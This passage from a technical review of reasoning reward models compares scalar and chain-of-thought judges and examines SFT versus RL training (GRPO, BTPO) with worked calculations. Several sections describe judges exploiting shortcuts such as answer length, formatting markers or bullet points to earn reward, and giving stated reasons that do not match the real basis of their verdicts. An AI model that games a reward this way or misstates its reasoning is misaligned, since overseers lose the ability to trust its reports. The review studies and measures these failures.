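The reasoning critic's relative advantage over the scalar critic roughly doubled outside the training distribution, and its absolute advantage grew from 0.0135 to between 0.0275 and 0.0515. The scalar critic's error rose only on MATH-500. It was lower than usual on the other two sets, probably because the policy fails at most AIME problems however it begins, so a prediction near zero is usually close. These results suggest that the reasoning critic gains more from unfamiliar problems than the scalar critic does, not that the scalar critic collapses on them.

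The reasoning critic's prompt also included the policy's size and average success rate, which the scalar critic didn't have. In a separate test, removing these hints and the instruction to infer the policy's abilities raised the reasoning critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058, an increase equal to about half of its in-distribution lead over the scalar critic. There is no matching test on the shifted problem sets.

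Choosing the better of two possible next steps is closer to a reward model's job. On this task, the reasoning critic was right 71.1% of the time and the scalar critic 60.4%. With eight candidates, the figures were 33.2% and 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the difference. A transformer that answers in one pass performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however large it is. Such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that most complexity theorists believe is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Some value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P. A model that can write a long enough trace can solve every problem in P, because each token adds another sequential step.

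Their scaling experiment fits this account. They trained scalar critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate. The reasoning critics improved steadily with size and varied less between runs. However, the theory concerns the hardest cases and assumes that reasoning traces can be as long as needed, while real traces are short. It gives good reason to expect reasoning to help with long calculations, but no particular reason to expect it to help with matters of taste.

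Reasoning was also not enough without suitable training. GPT-5, prompted with the same hints, had an error of 0.129, almost twice that of the trained scalar critic. It could follow the mathematics but had not been trained on how often this particular policy succeeds.

### Creative writing and strong scalar models

Written reasoning can expose an arithmetic error, but there is no comparable check for whether a story is engaging. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry and generative reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories labelled with human preferences. Both kinds reached 78% accuracy on 2,480 held-out comparisons, so the type of reward model made no visible difference. Training on readers' choices did help, since the best general language model prompted as a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

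The tie counts against a general advantage for generative models, but it isn't strong evidence about unfamiliar data. The test stories came from Reddit, like the training stories, and Mahan and colleagues also found a tie on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The test could also easily miss a difference of a point or two. With 2,480 independent comparisons, a score of 78% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and *EnGRICH* notes that the released test set contains repeated comparisons, which makes the true margin wider. In a follow-up study with human readers, the trained reward models also agreed with people about new stories written by language models, so both approaches are worth considering in this domain.

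Scalar models with good training data have also done well on tests far from their training sets. On RewardBench 2, a small scalar Skywork model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro overall but trailed it on mathematics. The two models differ in both data and architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, it matches the pattern in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where reasoning helped with mathematics and code but hardly mattered for chat or safety.

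### Which comparisons are fair?

The table below lists the comparisons by what they held constant. The last column names the design that did better outside the training distribution.

| Comparison | Same base model? | Same training data? | Computation per verdict | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan et al.: letter only against scalar | Yes | Yes | Similar | Letter only |
| Mahan et al., UltraFeedback: one trace against letter only | Yes | Same pairs | Much more for the trace | About level |
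| Mahan et al., UltraFeedback: 32 traces against letter only | Yes | Same pairs | Much more for the traces | Traces |
| *GRAM*: letter only against scalar | Yes | Yes | Similar | Letter only |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*: main comparison | No | Extra ratings for the trace | Over 100 times more for the trace | Trace, in most cases |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*: original Llama | Yes | Extra ratings for the trace | Over 100 times more for the trace | Scalar |
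| Shan et al.: value models | Yes | Extra traces and hints for the reasoning critic | Much more for the reasoning critic | Reasoning critic |

The best-controlled results, from two independent groups, favour reward models that write their verdict as text over those that output a score from a scalar head. These results are for models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on older, noisier preference data. The evidence that the chain of thought itself helps is strongest on tasks where the answer can be checked by working through it, and for judges that either started from a model with strong reasoning skills or trained on contrasting chains of thought that they generated themselves.

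None of these experiments compares the two designs using equal computation. A developer with enough computation for 32 traces per verdict could instead train a scalar model on a much larger base, or average the scores of several scalar models. Either might achieve some of the same gain in accuracy, but the experiments include neither as a baseline. The gains from voting therefore show that extra computation can improve accuracy, but not whether writing traces is the best way to use it.

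In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the scalar model trained on the multilingual subset took 6 node-hours, while the reasoning judge took 3,264. The scalar model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.7% for the judge, but was 5.7 points behind on JudgeBench. The paper describes reasoning judges as impractical for most RL and uses scalar models to train its own policies. Of those scalar models, the one that scored higher on RM-Bench produced the weaker policy.

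## What does reinforcement learning add after supervised fine-tuning?

Many recent chain-of-thought reward models are trained in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce reasoning traces that end in the right verdict. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes second, it writes its own traces, and training makes the ones with correct verdicts more probable. In the experiment that most directly measures where RL helps, it helped most on response pairs similar to the training data. This conflicts with a common justification for the second stage, that SFT alone overfits and RL generalises better. If that were true of reward models, RL should help most on pairs unlike the training data.

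### The two-stage recipe

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of about 10,000 human comparisons. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, first judged every pair ten times. The researchers kept the longest trace whose verdict matched the human label, and dropped the pair if all ten verdicts were wrong. That left about 6,000 pairs. The judge then learned to reproduce each trace and verdict, with the loss

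L = −ln P(trace) − ln P(verdict | trace)

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the two answers. A trace often runs to more than a thousand tokens and the verdict to very few, so nearly all of this loss concerns the wording of the trace. A judge can lower it a long way just by learning to write like QwQ-32B.

In the RL stage, the judge writes eight traces about each pair, with no target text to imitate. Each trace earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what else the trace says.

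*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with different traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts and got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. OpenAI's o3 then received each faulty trace with the right verdict and wrote a corrected version. SFT used fewer than 9,000 examples, and RL used 64,000. The judge is instructed to start by classifying each pair according to its prompt. For mathematics, code or several steps of deduction, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For ordinary chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and then applies them.

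Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, ran RL both before and after SFT. They trained QwQ-32B with RL on verdicts, had the resulting judge write traces, and fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B on the best of them. A last round of RL used only hard pairs, on which the fine-tuned judge had given at least one wrong verdict in several attempts. To choose the best trace for each pair, they took those with the right verdict and calculated

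R* = average probability of the trace's tokens × average probability of the verdict's tokens

Suppose one trace has averages of 0.85 and 0.98, and another has 0.75 and 0.99. Their scores are 0.83 and 0.74, so the first goes into the training set.

R* favours traces that the model finds predictable, while the *Think-RM* rule favours long ones, which tend to contain second thoughts and detours. In *Think-RM*, training on the longest traces beat training on the shortest on every benchmark used. In *ReasonGRM*, choosing correct traces by R* rather than at random added 0.3 to 0.8 points on RewardBench across three smaller models. But fine-tuning those models on randomly chosen correct traces had already added between 4.3 and 10.6 points, so having suitable traces mattered much more than choosing between them. The two rules also conflict less than they seem to, because R* averages over tokens and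 so doesn't fall merely because a trace is long.

### One step of GRPO

All three teams use GRPO for the RL stage. The method compares each trace with the others that the judge wrote about the same pair, and so needs no second model to predict what reward to expect. A trace's advantage is

A = (r − r̄) / s

where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight verdicts are right. Using the formula in *Think-RM*, which divides by one less than the group size,

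r̄ = 6/8 = 0.75

s = √[(6 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.75²) / 7] = 0.463

Each correct trace gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.463 = +0.54, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.463 = −1.62. Training raises the probability of every token in a correct trace and lowers it in a wrong one, in proportion to the size of its advantage. The two wrong traces have the same total weight as the six correct ones, since 2 × 1.62 = 6 × 0.54. *RM-R1* uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead, which would give the same advantages because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the spread.

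GRPO also limits the size of each step. With a limit of 20%, as in *RM-R1*, a positive advantage no longer raises a trace's probability once the update has made the trace 1.2 times as probable as it was when the judge generated it. GRPO penalises drift from the judge's starting point too, as in policy training.

If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. A judge that gets a pair right 90% of the time will produce eight correct verdicts 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time, and one that gets it right 99% of the time will do so 92% of the time. Easy pairs therefore drop out of training automatically. This is one plausible reason for RL to overfit less than Bradley-Terry training or SFT. Bradley-Terry training keeps widening the gap between answers it already ranks correctly, and SFT keeps fitting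 the words of the trace.

The drawback is that the hardest pairs also drop out, because a judge that misjudges a pair nearly every time rarely produces the correct trace it would need to learn from. Chen, Gao and colleagues deliberately skip both the easiest and the hardest groups, on the grounds that the easiest teach little and the hardest could destabilise training.

Partial credit can keep some of these groups useful. In a second version of Think-RM, the judge outputs a score from −3 to 3, excluding zero, for which answer is better and by how much. It earns a reward of 1 for the exact score and 0.5 for picking the right answer with the wrong strength. If all eight traces pick the right answer but only four get the strength right, those four get an advantage of +0.94 and the other four get −0.94. Without partial credit for strength, all eight would get the same reward and an advantage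 of zero.

### Accuracy after each stage

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three judges. The Think-RM figures are for the version that only names the better answer. RMB is a benchmark of everyday scenarios that tests best-of-N selection as well as pairwise comparison.

| Judge and test | Base model | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-RM, held-out HelpSteer2 (in-distribution) | 67.47 | 74.86 | Not tested | 81.53 |
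| Think-RM, HelpSteer3 (moderate shift) | 65.29 | 71.48 | Not tested | 73.28 |
| Think-RM, RewardBench | 70.95 | 85.44 | Not tested | 86.35 |
| Think-RM, RM-Bench | 63.79 | 75.19 | Not tested | 75.06 |
| RM-R1, RewardBench | 85.8 | 89.0 (less data) | 89.5 to 90.8 | 91.4 |
| RM-R1, RM-Bench | Not reported | 76.3 (less data) | Not reported | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, RMB | Not reported | 72.0 (less data) | Not reported | 73.0 |
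| ReasonGRM, RewardBench | 90.43 (already trained by RL) | 92.11 (traces from the RL-only judge) | 91.98 | 92.30 |

Only *Think-RM* includes an in-distribution test, and its results go against the usual claim. RL added 6.7 points on that test (held-out HelpSteer2 pairs), 1.8 on HelpSteer3 and 0.9 on RewardBench, and lowered accuracy by 0.1 on RM-Bench. SFT had added 7.4, 6.2, 14.5 and 11.4 points on the same tests. RL's largest gain was therefore in distribution, while SFT helped most on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which are out of distribution. *Think-RM* says that judges trained with both stages substantially outperform SFT-only judges out of distribution, but RL's changes of +0.9 and −0.1 points on those two benchmarks don't support that.

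The gains were less regular for the version that states a strength, where RL added 1.8 points on held-out pairs, 3.5 on HelpSteer3, 1.3 on RewardBench and 0.4 on RM-Bench. Perhaps partial credit helped this judge learn something more general, but it also trained on a different and smaller set of pairs. In both versions, SFT still accounted for nearly all the improvement on the two most distant tests.

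RL made the traces shorter. On RM-Bench, the average length fell from 3,229 tokens to 1,799 with almost no change in accuracy, and on RewardBench from 2,267 to 1,423. The reward doesn't depend on length, so either shorter traces must have been right more often, or the judge must have dropped passages that didn't affect the verdict. For a developer who pays per token, the 44% saving on RM-Bench may be worth more than another point of accuracy.

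### The traces that SFT imitates

How SFT affects generalisation depends on what the judge copies. Hong, Yu and colleagues also trained judges on two kinds of short explanation: those written by HelpSteer2's human annotators, and those QwQ-32B writes for the reader after its long private reasoning. All three judges in this table were trained from the same model on the same pairs, without RL.

| Text the judge learned to write | Held-out HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
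|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 80.97 | 72.03 | 80.79 | 67.79 |
| QwQ-32B's explanation | 76.14 | 72.01 | 78.26 | 67.51 |
| QwQ-32B's long working | 74.86 | 71.48 | 85.44 | 75.19 |

The last two rows share an author, so authorship can't explain the difference between them. Learning to write the long working instead of the short explanation lowered the score by 1.3 points in distribution but raised it by 7.2 and 7.7 points on the two distant benchmarks, far more than RL added afterwards.

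The human explanations gave the best in-distribution score, which makes sense because they record the annotators' reasons for the labels. They helped much less on RewardBench and RM-Bench, where correctness often decides the label. Long reasoning gives the judge practice in checking answers, which is useful whoever the annotators are.

Even with 16 votes per verdict, the judge trained on QwQ-32B's explanations still scored lower on RM-Bench than the finished Think-RM, at 68.55% compared with 75.06%. It also used about 6,300 tokens per verdict, while Think-RM used about 1,800. At this scale, one long trace was a better use of computation than many short ones.

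The gain attributed to SFT may include some indirect benefit from RL. QwQ-32B belongs to a family of reasoning models whose long reasoning comes from RL, so a smaller model trained to copy its traces also learns habits that RL produced in the larger one.

### RM-R1 and the value of keeping the trace

Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that RL alone is insufficient, but on RewardBench it came close to their full recipe. Starting from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, RL without SFT raised the average score from 85.8% to 89.5% with a plain prompt. The score reached 90.1% when the prompt asked for criteria, and 90.8% when it also separated chat from reasoning. The full recipe scored 91.4%. RL with the best prompt therefore achieved 5.0 points of the full recipe's 5.6-point gain, although some of that may come from the prompt itself.

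Compared with the best RL-only judge, starting with SFT raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 92.3% to 95.3% but lowered accuracy on reasoning items from 96.3% to 95.2%, although the paper describes the improvement as across the board. The gain on chat only recovered most of the 3.5 points lost in RL-only training, since the untrained model had scored 95.8%.

Four other runs help show what the second stage contributed. In some of them, the judge learned to give a verdict without any reasoning.

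| Training | Data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts | 9K | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| SFT on traces | 9K | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| SFT on traces, then SFT on verdicts | All | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| SFT on traces, then RL | All | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The large difference in RMB score between the last two rows seems to come from whether the judge writes a reasoning trace, rather than from RL. After the same first stage, more SFT lowered the score from 72.0 to 65.4, while RL raised it to 73.0. However, the extra SFT also trained the judge to give a verdict without reasoning. Both judges that give only a verdict score between 65 and 67 on RMB, while both that write traces score between 72 and 73, with or without RL.

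RL itself added at most 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB. Some of this gain may come from extra data, because the RL judge was trained on about eight times as many pairs as the judge trained only on traces. SFT on traces for all the pairs would show how much, but it would be expensive because a strong model would have to write some 64,000 more traces. Part of RL's appeal is that it can use those pairs with only their labels.

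The first stage may also change which criteria the judge chooses. In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by RL alone gave relevance a weight of 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity 30% each, and it picked the answer with the longer list, which was partly wrong. The fully trained RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% and picked the other answer, matching the label. The researchers attribute the better criteria to the traces from Claude and o3. This is a single example, and the trace they praise is also flawed, since it dismisses "vision loss" as untypical although the disease can damage the retina.

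RL without SFT first was also less stable. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, the traces grew steadily longer and the reward dropped sharply near the end. With SFT first, the reward rose smoothly, and the traces became shorter before they grew again.

### Base models that can already reason

For some versions of RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues skipped their own SFT stage and started from Qwen models that had already been trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by RL. After RL on preference verdicts, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1 for the version built on an ordinary instruction-following model. Most of this lead came from mathematics (91.8% against 80.2%) and code (74.1% against 66.8%). On RMB, the version built on the DeepSeek-R1 examples scored lower, at 69.8 against 73.0. Without scores for the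 starting model, we can't tell how much RL on preferences added to what the model could already do. The main comparison in *HelpSteer3-Preference* left a similar question open.

ReasonGRM has the same problem in a stronger form. QwQ-32B scored 90.43% on RewardBench before any training as a judge, which left little room for improvement. RL alone added 1.55 points. SFT of the original model on traces from the RL-trained judge raised its score to 92.11%. ReasonGRM calls this a further increase of 1.68 points, but 1.68 is the gain over the original QwQ-32B. The gain over the RL-only judge is 0.13 points.

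The final RL stage added another 0.19 points. Chance alone could move a RewardBench score in this range by about a point, so neither of these small differences means much. Scores on individual sections changed more. Although the final stage trained only on hard pairs, accuracy fell from 86.18% to 83.55% on Chat Hard and from 91.82% to 90.81% on safety, while it rose from 92.60% to 96.09% on ordinary chat. The training pairs were hard for the fine-tuned judge, but they may have little in common with the pairs RewardBench's designers made difficult. Some of the training pairs may have been hard only because their labels were wrong.

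Chen, Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in the training data. In about 30% of the Skywork pairs, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the chosen ones lacked. They removed these pairs. If they hadn't, a reward for correct verdicts would have reinforced spotting the marker as much as checking the mathematics. ReasonGRM started from the same dataset, so its training data may have included the marker too.

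### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

GRPO treats a preference verdict as either right or wrong, like the answer to a mathematics problem. Feng and colleagues argue that this discards what makes the Bradley-Terry model reliable. Their alternative, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), trains the single-answer judge described earlier, where an answer's strength is the judge's average probability of "Yes" over reasoning traces.

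Let p⁺ be that average for the chosen answer and p⁻ the average for the rejected one. The loss is −ln[p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)]. Its gradient is

−[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] × (∇ ln p⁺ − ∇ ln p⁻)

The factor in square brackets is the probability of the wrong order, and the rest says to raise p⁺ and lower p⁻. Feng and colleagues do this by sampling a few traces and weighting each by its share of the total:

ω = (its probability of "Yes") / (the sum over all sampled traces for that answer)

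Suppose four traces about the chosen answer give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and four about the rejected answer give 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the judge gives the wrong order a probability of 0.4. Among the traces about the chosen answer, the first has a weight of 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.38 and the last has 0.04, so training makes the first much more probable and hardly affects the last. Training makes the traces about the rejected answer less probable, especially the one with the highest "Yes" probability, 0.7. The judge also learns to give a higher "Yes" probability after traces about the chosen answer and a lower one after traces about the rejected answer. All these changes are multiplied by the probability of the wrong order, which starts at 0.4 and shrinks as the judge learns the pair.

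The weight GRPO gives a pair depends on how often the judge gets it right, so Feng and colleagues are not quite right that earlier RL methods weight every pair equally, and so overfit pairs the judge has already learned while neglecting the others. In a group of eight verdicts, the positive advantages sum to 3.74 when four are right, 2.47 when either one or seven are right, and zero when all are. GRPO therefore gives a pair that the judge nearly always gets wrong no more weight than one it nearly always gets right, whereas BTPO gives it much more. BTPO also gives this extra weight to mislabelled pairs, as ordinary Bradley-Terry training does.

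The researchers tested BTPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, on following complex instructions, and on mathematics. This table gives accuracy in per cent for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 as released | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| RM-R1 with further training on each dataset | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.9 |
| GRPO on pairwise verdicts | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
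| BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |

Judges trained with GRPO also did substantially worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Feng and colleagues conclude from results like these that turning preference modelling into a generation task and applying standard RL "can harm generalization".

Most of the test pairs come from the same sources as the training pairs, so the experiment mainly measures in-distribution accuracy. The GRPO judges also had no SFT stage. The researchers attribute the worst scores partly to formatting errors, and they raised any score below 50% to 50%. They included RM-R1, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning, to rule out missing SFT as the cause of the low scores. But RM-R1's score of 55% on mathematics is hard to reconcile with the 67.0% that Chen, Li and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter version on the mathematics items of RM-Bench, a difficult benchmark.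 RM-R1 learned to solve problems in traces of up to 8,192 tokens, while the BTPO experiments capped training traces at 1,000. If a similar cap applied in testing, it might have cut RM-R1 off before it gave a verdict. Three judges with different training also all scored exactly 52.2% on instructions, which looks more like a shared failure than equal skill.

An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct isolates the effect better because it changes only one part of the method. BTPO scored 70.5%, 61.4% and 81.6% on the three tasks with the factor for the wrong order, and 59.1%, 58.5% and 62.1% without it. With the factor, BTPO beat a plain Bradley-Terry model by 1.3 to 4.4 points, but without it BTPO did worse than the plain model on all three tasks. So a judge that reasons can do worse than one that doesn't if its training weights the pairs badly.

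These results conflict less than they seem to with the gains from RL alone in *RM-R1* and *ReasonGRM*, because those papers began with 32-billion-parameter models that could already judge well, while Feng and colleagues used models of 3 to 8 billion. Chen, Li and colleagues themselves say that weaker models trained by RL alone often fail to find good criteria. GRPO can only reinforce traces that the judge already writes occasionally, so it can do little for a judge that rarely writes good ones.

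### The wider dispute over SFT and RL

The idea that RL generalises better than SFT owes much to work outside reward modelling. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". On the text version of the navigation task, RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The RL runs started from a model that had already gone through some SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a usable format. The paper therefore supports SFT followed by RL, and Chen, Li and colleagues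 cite it as a reason for their RL stage.

In the card game, each SFT target includes the old rule along with the solution. The sentence in the prompt that states the rule never changes, so the model can fit thousands of these targets without using it. The narrow SFT data may therefore have caused the failure. Replies in 2026 took up this possibility, some stressing the role of the SFT data and others the filtering of hard examples. *Think-RM* fits the emphasis on SFT data well. It trained three judges on different explanations, and changing the explanations used in SFT changed accuracy on distant tests by more than seven points.

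Chen, Li and colleagues formalise the argument about filtering. A judge could rely on a sound feature, such as correctness, or a trivial one, such as length. The two usually agree, and the judge can learn which to rely on only from pairs where they disagree. Researchers build SFT data by keeping only the traces that earned a high reward. If such pairs are more common among the discarded traces, the filtered data will contain too few of them.

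For example, suppose 70% of a model's traces reach the right verdict. The better answer is the shorter one in 5% of those cases, and in 40% of the cases where the verdict is wrong. Across all the traces, length points the wrong way in

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 15.5%

of cases, but in only 5% of the filtered ones. In the SFT data, length looks like a much better guide than it is. RL keeps the failures and gives them a negative advantage, so the judge can learn from them that length isn't reliable.

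The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it fits *RM-R1* poorly, because *RM-R1* used o3 to correct the faulty traces and so kept the difficult pairs in the SFT data. It fits *Think-RM* better, because *Think-RM* dropped every pair that QwQ-32B misjudged in all ten attempts. But RL in that experiment apparently used the same reduced set, so it could not learn from the dropped pairs either. This may partly explain why RL added so little on the distant benchmarks.

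Other results from 2026 vary widely. In a biology study, RL raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 39.2% to 95.1%. In a study of self-modelling (what a model can tell about itself), SFT before RL did worse than RL alone. In a preregistered test, whose analysis was fixed in advance, RL added 0.33 points. With results this far apart, the task, the starting model and the SFT data must account for much of the difference, and the order of the stages can't be the main factor.

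None of these experiments is on reward models, and only some of their lessons apply to reward models. One is that SFT can hurt as well as help, so an SFT stage needs to be compared with an RL-only run. *RM-R1* and *ReasonGRM* include this comparison, and SFT followed by RL scored 0.6 and 0.3 points higher on RewardBench than RL alone. Another is that the variety of the SFT data deserves as much attention as the choice between SFT and RL. Mahan and colleagues' comparison of STaR-SFT with STaR-DPO also shows that a judge can gain from contrasting its good and bad traces without GRPO.

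The large gains for RL are less likely to carry over to judging pairs of answers. In the card game, careless reasoning almost never produces 24 by luck, so a reward for the right answer is good evidence that the reasoning worked. When a model judges which of two answers is better, worthless reasoning earns the full reward half the time, so RL needs many more samples to distinguish good reasoning from luck.

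A preference label also differs from the number 24 because it records what certain annotators preferred, including their habits and mistakes. RL rewards the judge for agreeing with those annotators, which improves its accuracy on held-out pairs they labelled but helps less on a benchmark with other criteria. This would explain why RL in *Think-RM* added 6.7 points on HelpSteer2 and nothing on RM-Bench.

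## Does a correct verdict mean the model judged for the right reasons?

A judge that writes out its reasoning can pick the better answer for a bad reason, and this should happen often when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose 60% of a judge's traces contain sound reasoning and lead to the correct verdict 95% of the time, while the other 40% rely on something irrelevant and lead to the correct verdict half the time. The judge is then right in 0.57 + 0.20 = 77% of cases, and about a quarter of its correct verdicts (0.20 / 0.77 = 26%) come from irrelevant reasoning.

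A reward based only on the verdict treats all correct traces the same. For example, a model might write eight traces about the ocean-animals pair, where the rater chose "Dolphin and shark." because the prompt asks for two species. In four traces, the model counts the species and picks the short answer. In two, it picks the short answer because short answers are easier to read, and in the other two it picks the longer list for its detail. GRPO would give each of the six correct traces the same positive advantage, so training would reinforce the remark about readability as strongly as the count. If the next prompt asks for five species, a model that judges by readability could choose an answer that lists only two.

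Over many pairs, RL should still discourage a reason that works only half the time, because sound reasons lead to more reward. A reason that usually works is harder to remove. If choosing the shorter answer is right in 80% of the training pairs and careful checking is right in 90%, their average rewards differ by only 0.1. On new data where length and quality are unrelated, the difference would grow to 0.4.

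### How often the stated reasons are wrong

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave a correct verdict but a flawed critique. It used held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices in writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid working were very rare.

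In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It writes that both are factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons. In their example, a judge compares two replies to a user who froze in front of an audience. It correctly picks the kinder reply, but its reason is that the reply has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, two 32-billion-parameter judges, RM-R1 and RRM-32B, were each right about 75% of the time. The reasons failed the check in 32.9% of RM-R1's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's.

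### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this comparison into a score called rationale consistency. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate, specific points, between three and seven per pair. The judge under test lists its five main reasons before its verdict. Another language model then scores how well each human point matches one of the judge's reasons, from 0 for a missing or vague match to 1 for a full one. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. For one pair,

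rationale consistency = total score of the best matching / number of human points

and the final figure is the average over all pairs.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips that convey the idea of playing in advance and stay within 100 characters. The annotators preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the annotators' four points, for a score of 75%. The reasons o3-mini gave matched none. It praised the second answer's emoji and clear labels, and gave it credit for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

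Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The score is the share of the human annotators' points that the judge also found, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. If the annotators listed four points and the judge gave only the decisive one, it would score 0.25. GPT-5 is also instructed to keep only criticisms, so accurate praise of the better answer may add nothing to the score. Scoring a second group of annotators the same way would show how high a careful person scores.

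### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on the product of two rewards:

reward = reward for reasons × reward for verdict

The first factor is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. The second is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verdict is correct, the annotators made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, one reason out of one has matched, and at the second, two out of three, so the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. If no reasons match, the reward is 0 even when the verdict is correct.

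The verdict has to stay in the formula. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own list.

The table compares judges trained in the same way except for the reward. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons and verdict | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
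| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons and verdict | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rewarding the judge for the verdict alone made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1%, while rewarding both the verdict and the reasons raised it to 37.2%. Before training, 17.8% of reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. That share rose to 62.0% with the verdict-only reward and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Part of that drop may be a change of format, since the combined reward trains the judge to match lists of criticisms.

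The researchers also used the larger judges to train a policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of chatbot answers, the policy scored 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% when trained with the other judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins of error.

### Training on critiques in ordinary language

Wang, Wang and colleagues use human critiques differently. A language model extracts the core arguments from the judge's critique and from the human one, then computes F1, which combines the share of the judge's arguments that match (precision) with the share of the human arguments it found (recall). If the annotators gave two core arguments and the judge gives three, including both of theirs, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and

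F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict, and 1 + λ for a correct verdict with F1 above 0.5. Unlike the product reward, it still gives credit for a correct verdict with poor reasons, but less than for one with good reasons.

Most preference datasets have no written critiques, and in the main experiment only about 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs had them. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the reward from the prompt, the answers and the judge's critique. The judge's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes less accurate, just as a reward model does when the policy it scores changes. The researchers therefore keep retraining MetaRM alongside the judge.

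The resulting judge worked better as a reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy than a judge trained only on verdicts. Four language models compared the two policies' answers and rated the new judge's policy better 52% of the time and the other policy better 39% of the time, with 8% ties. The new judge's policy also gave shorter answers.

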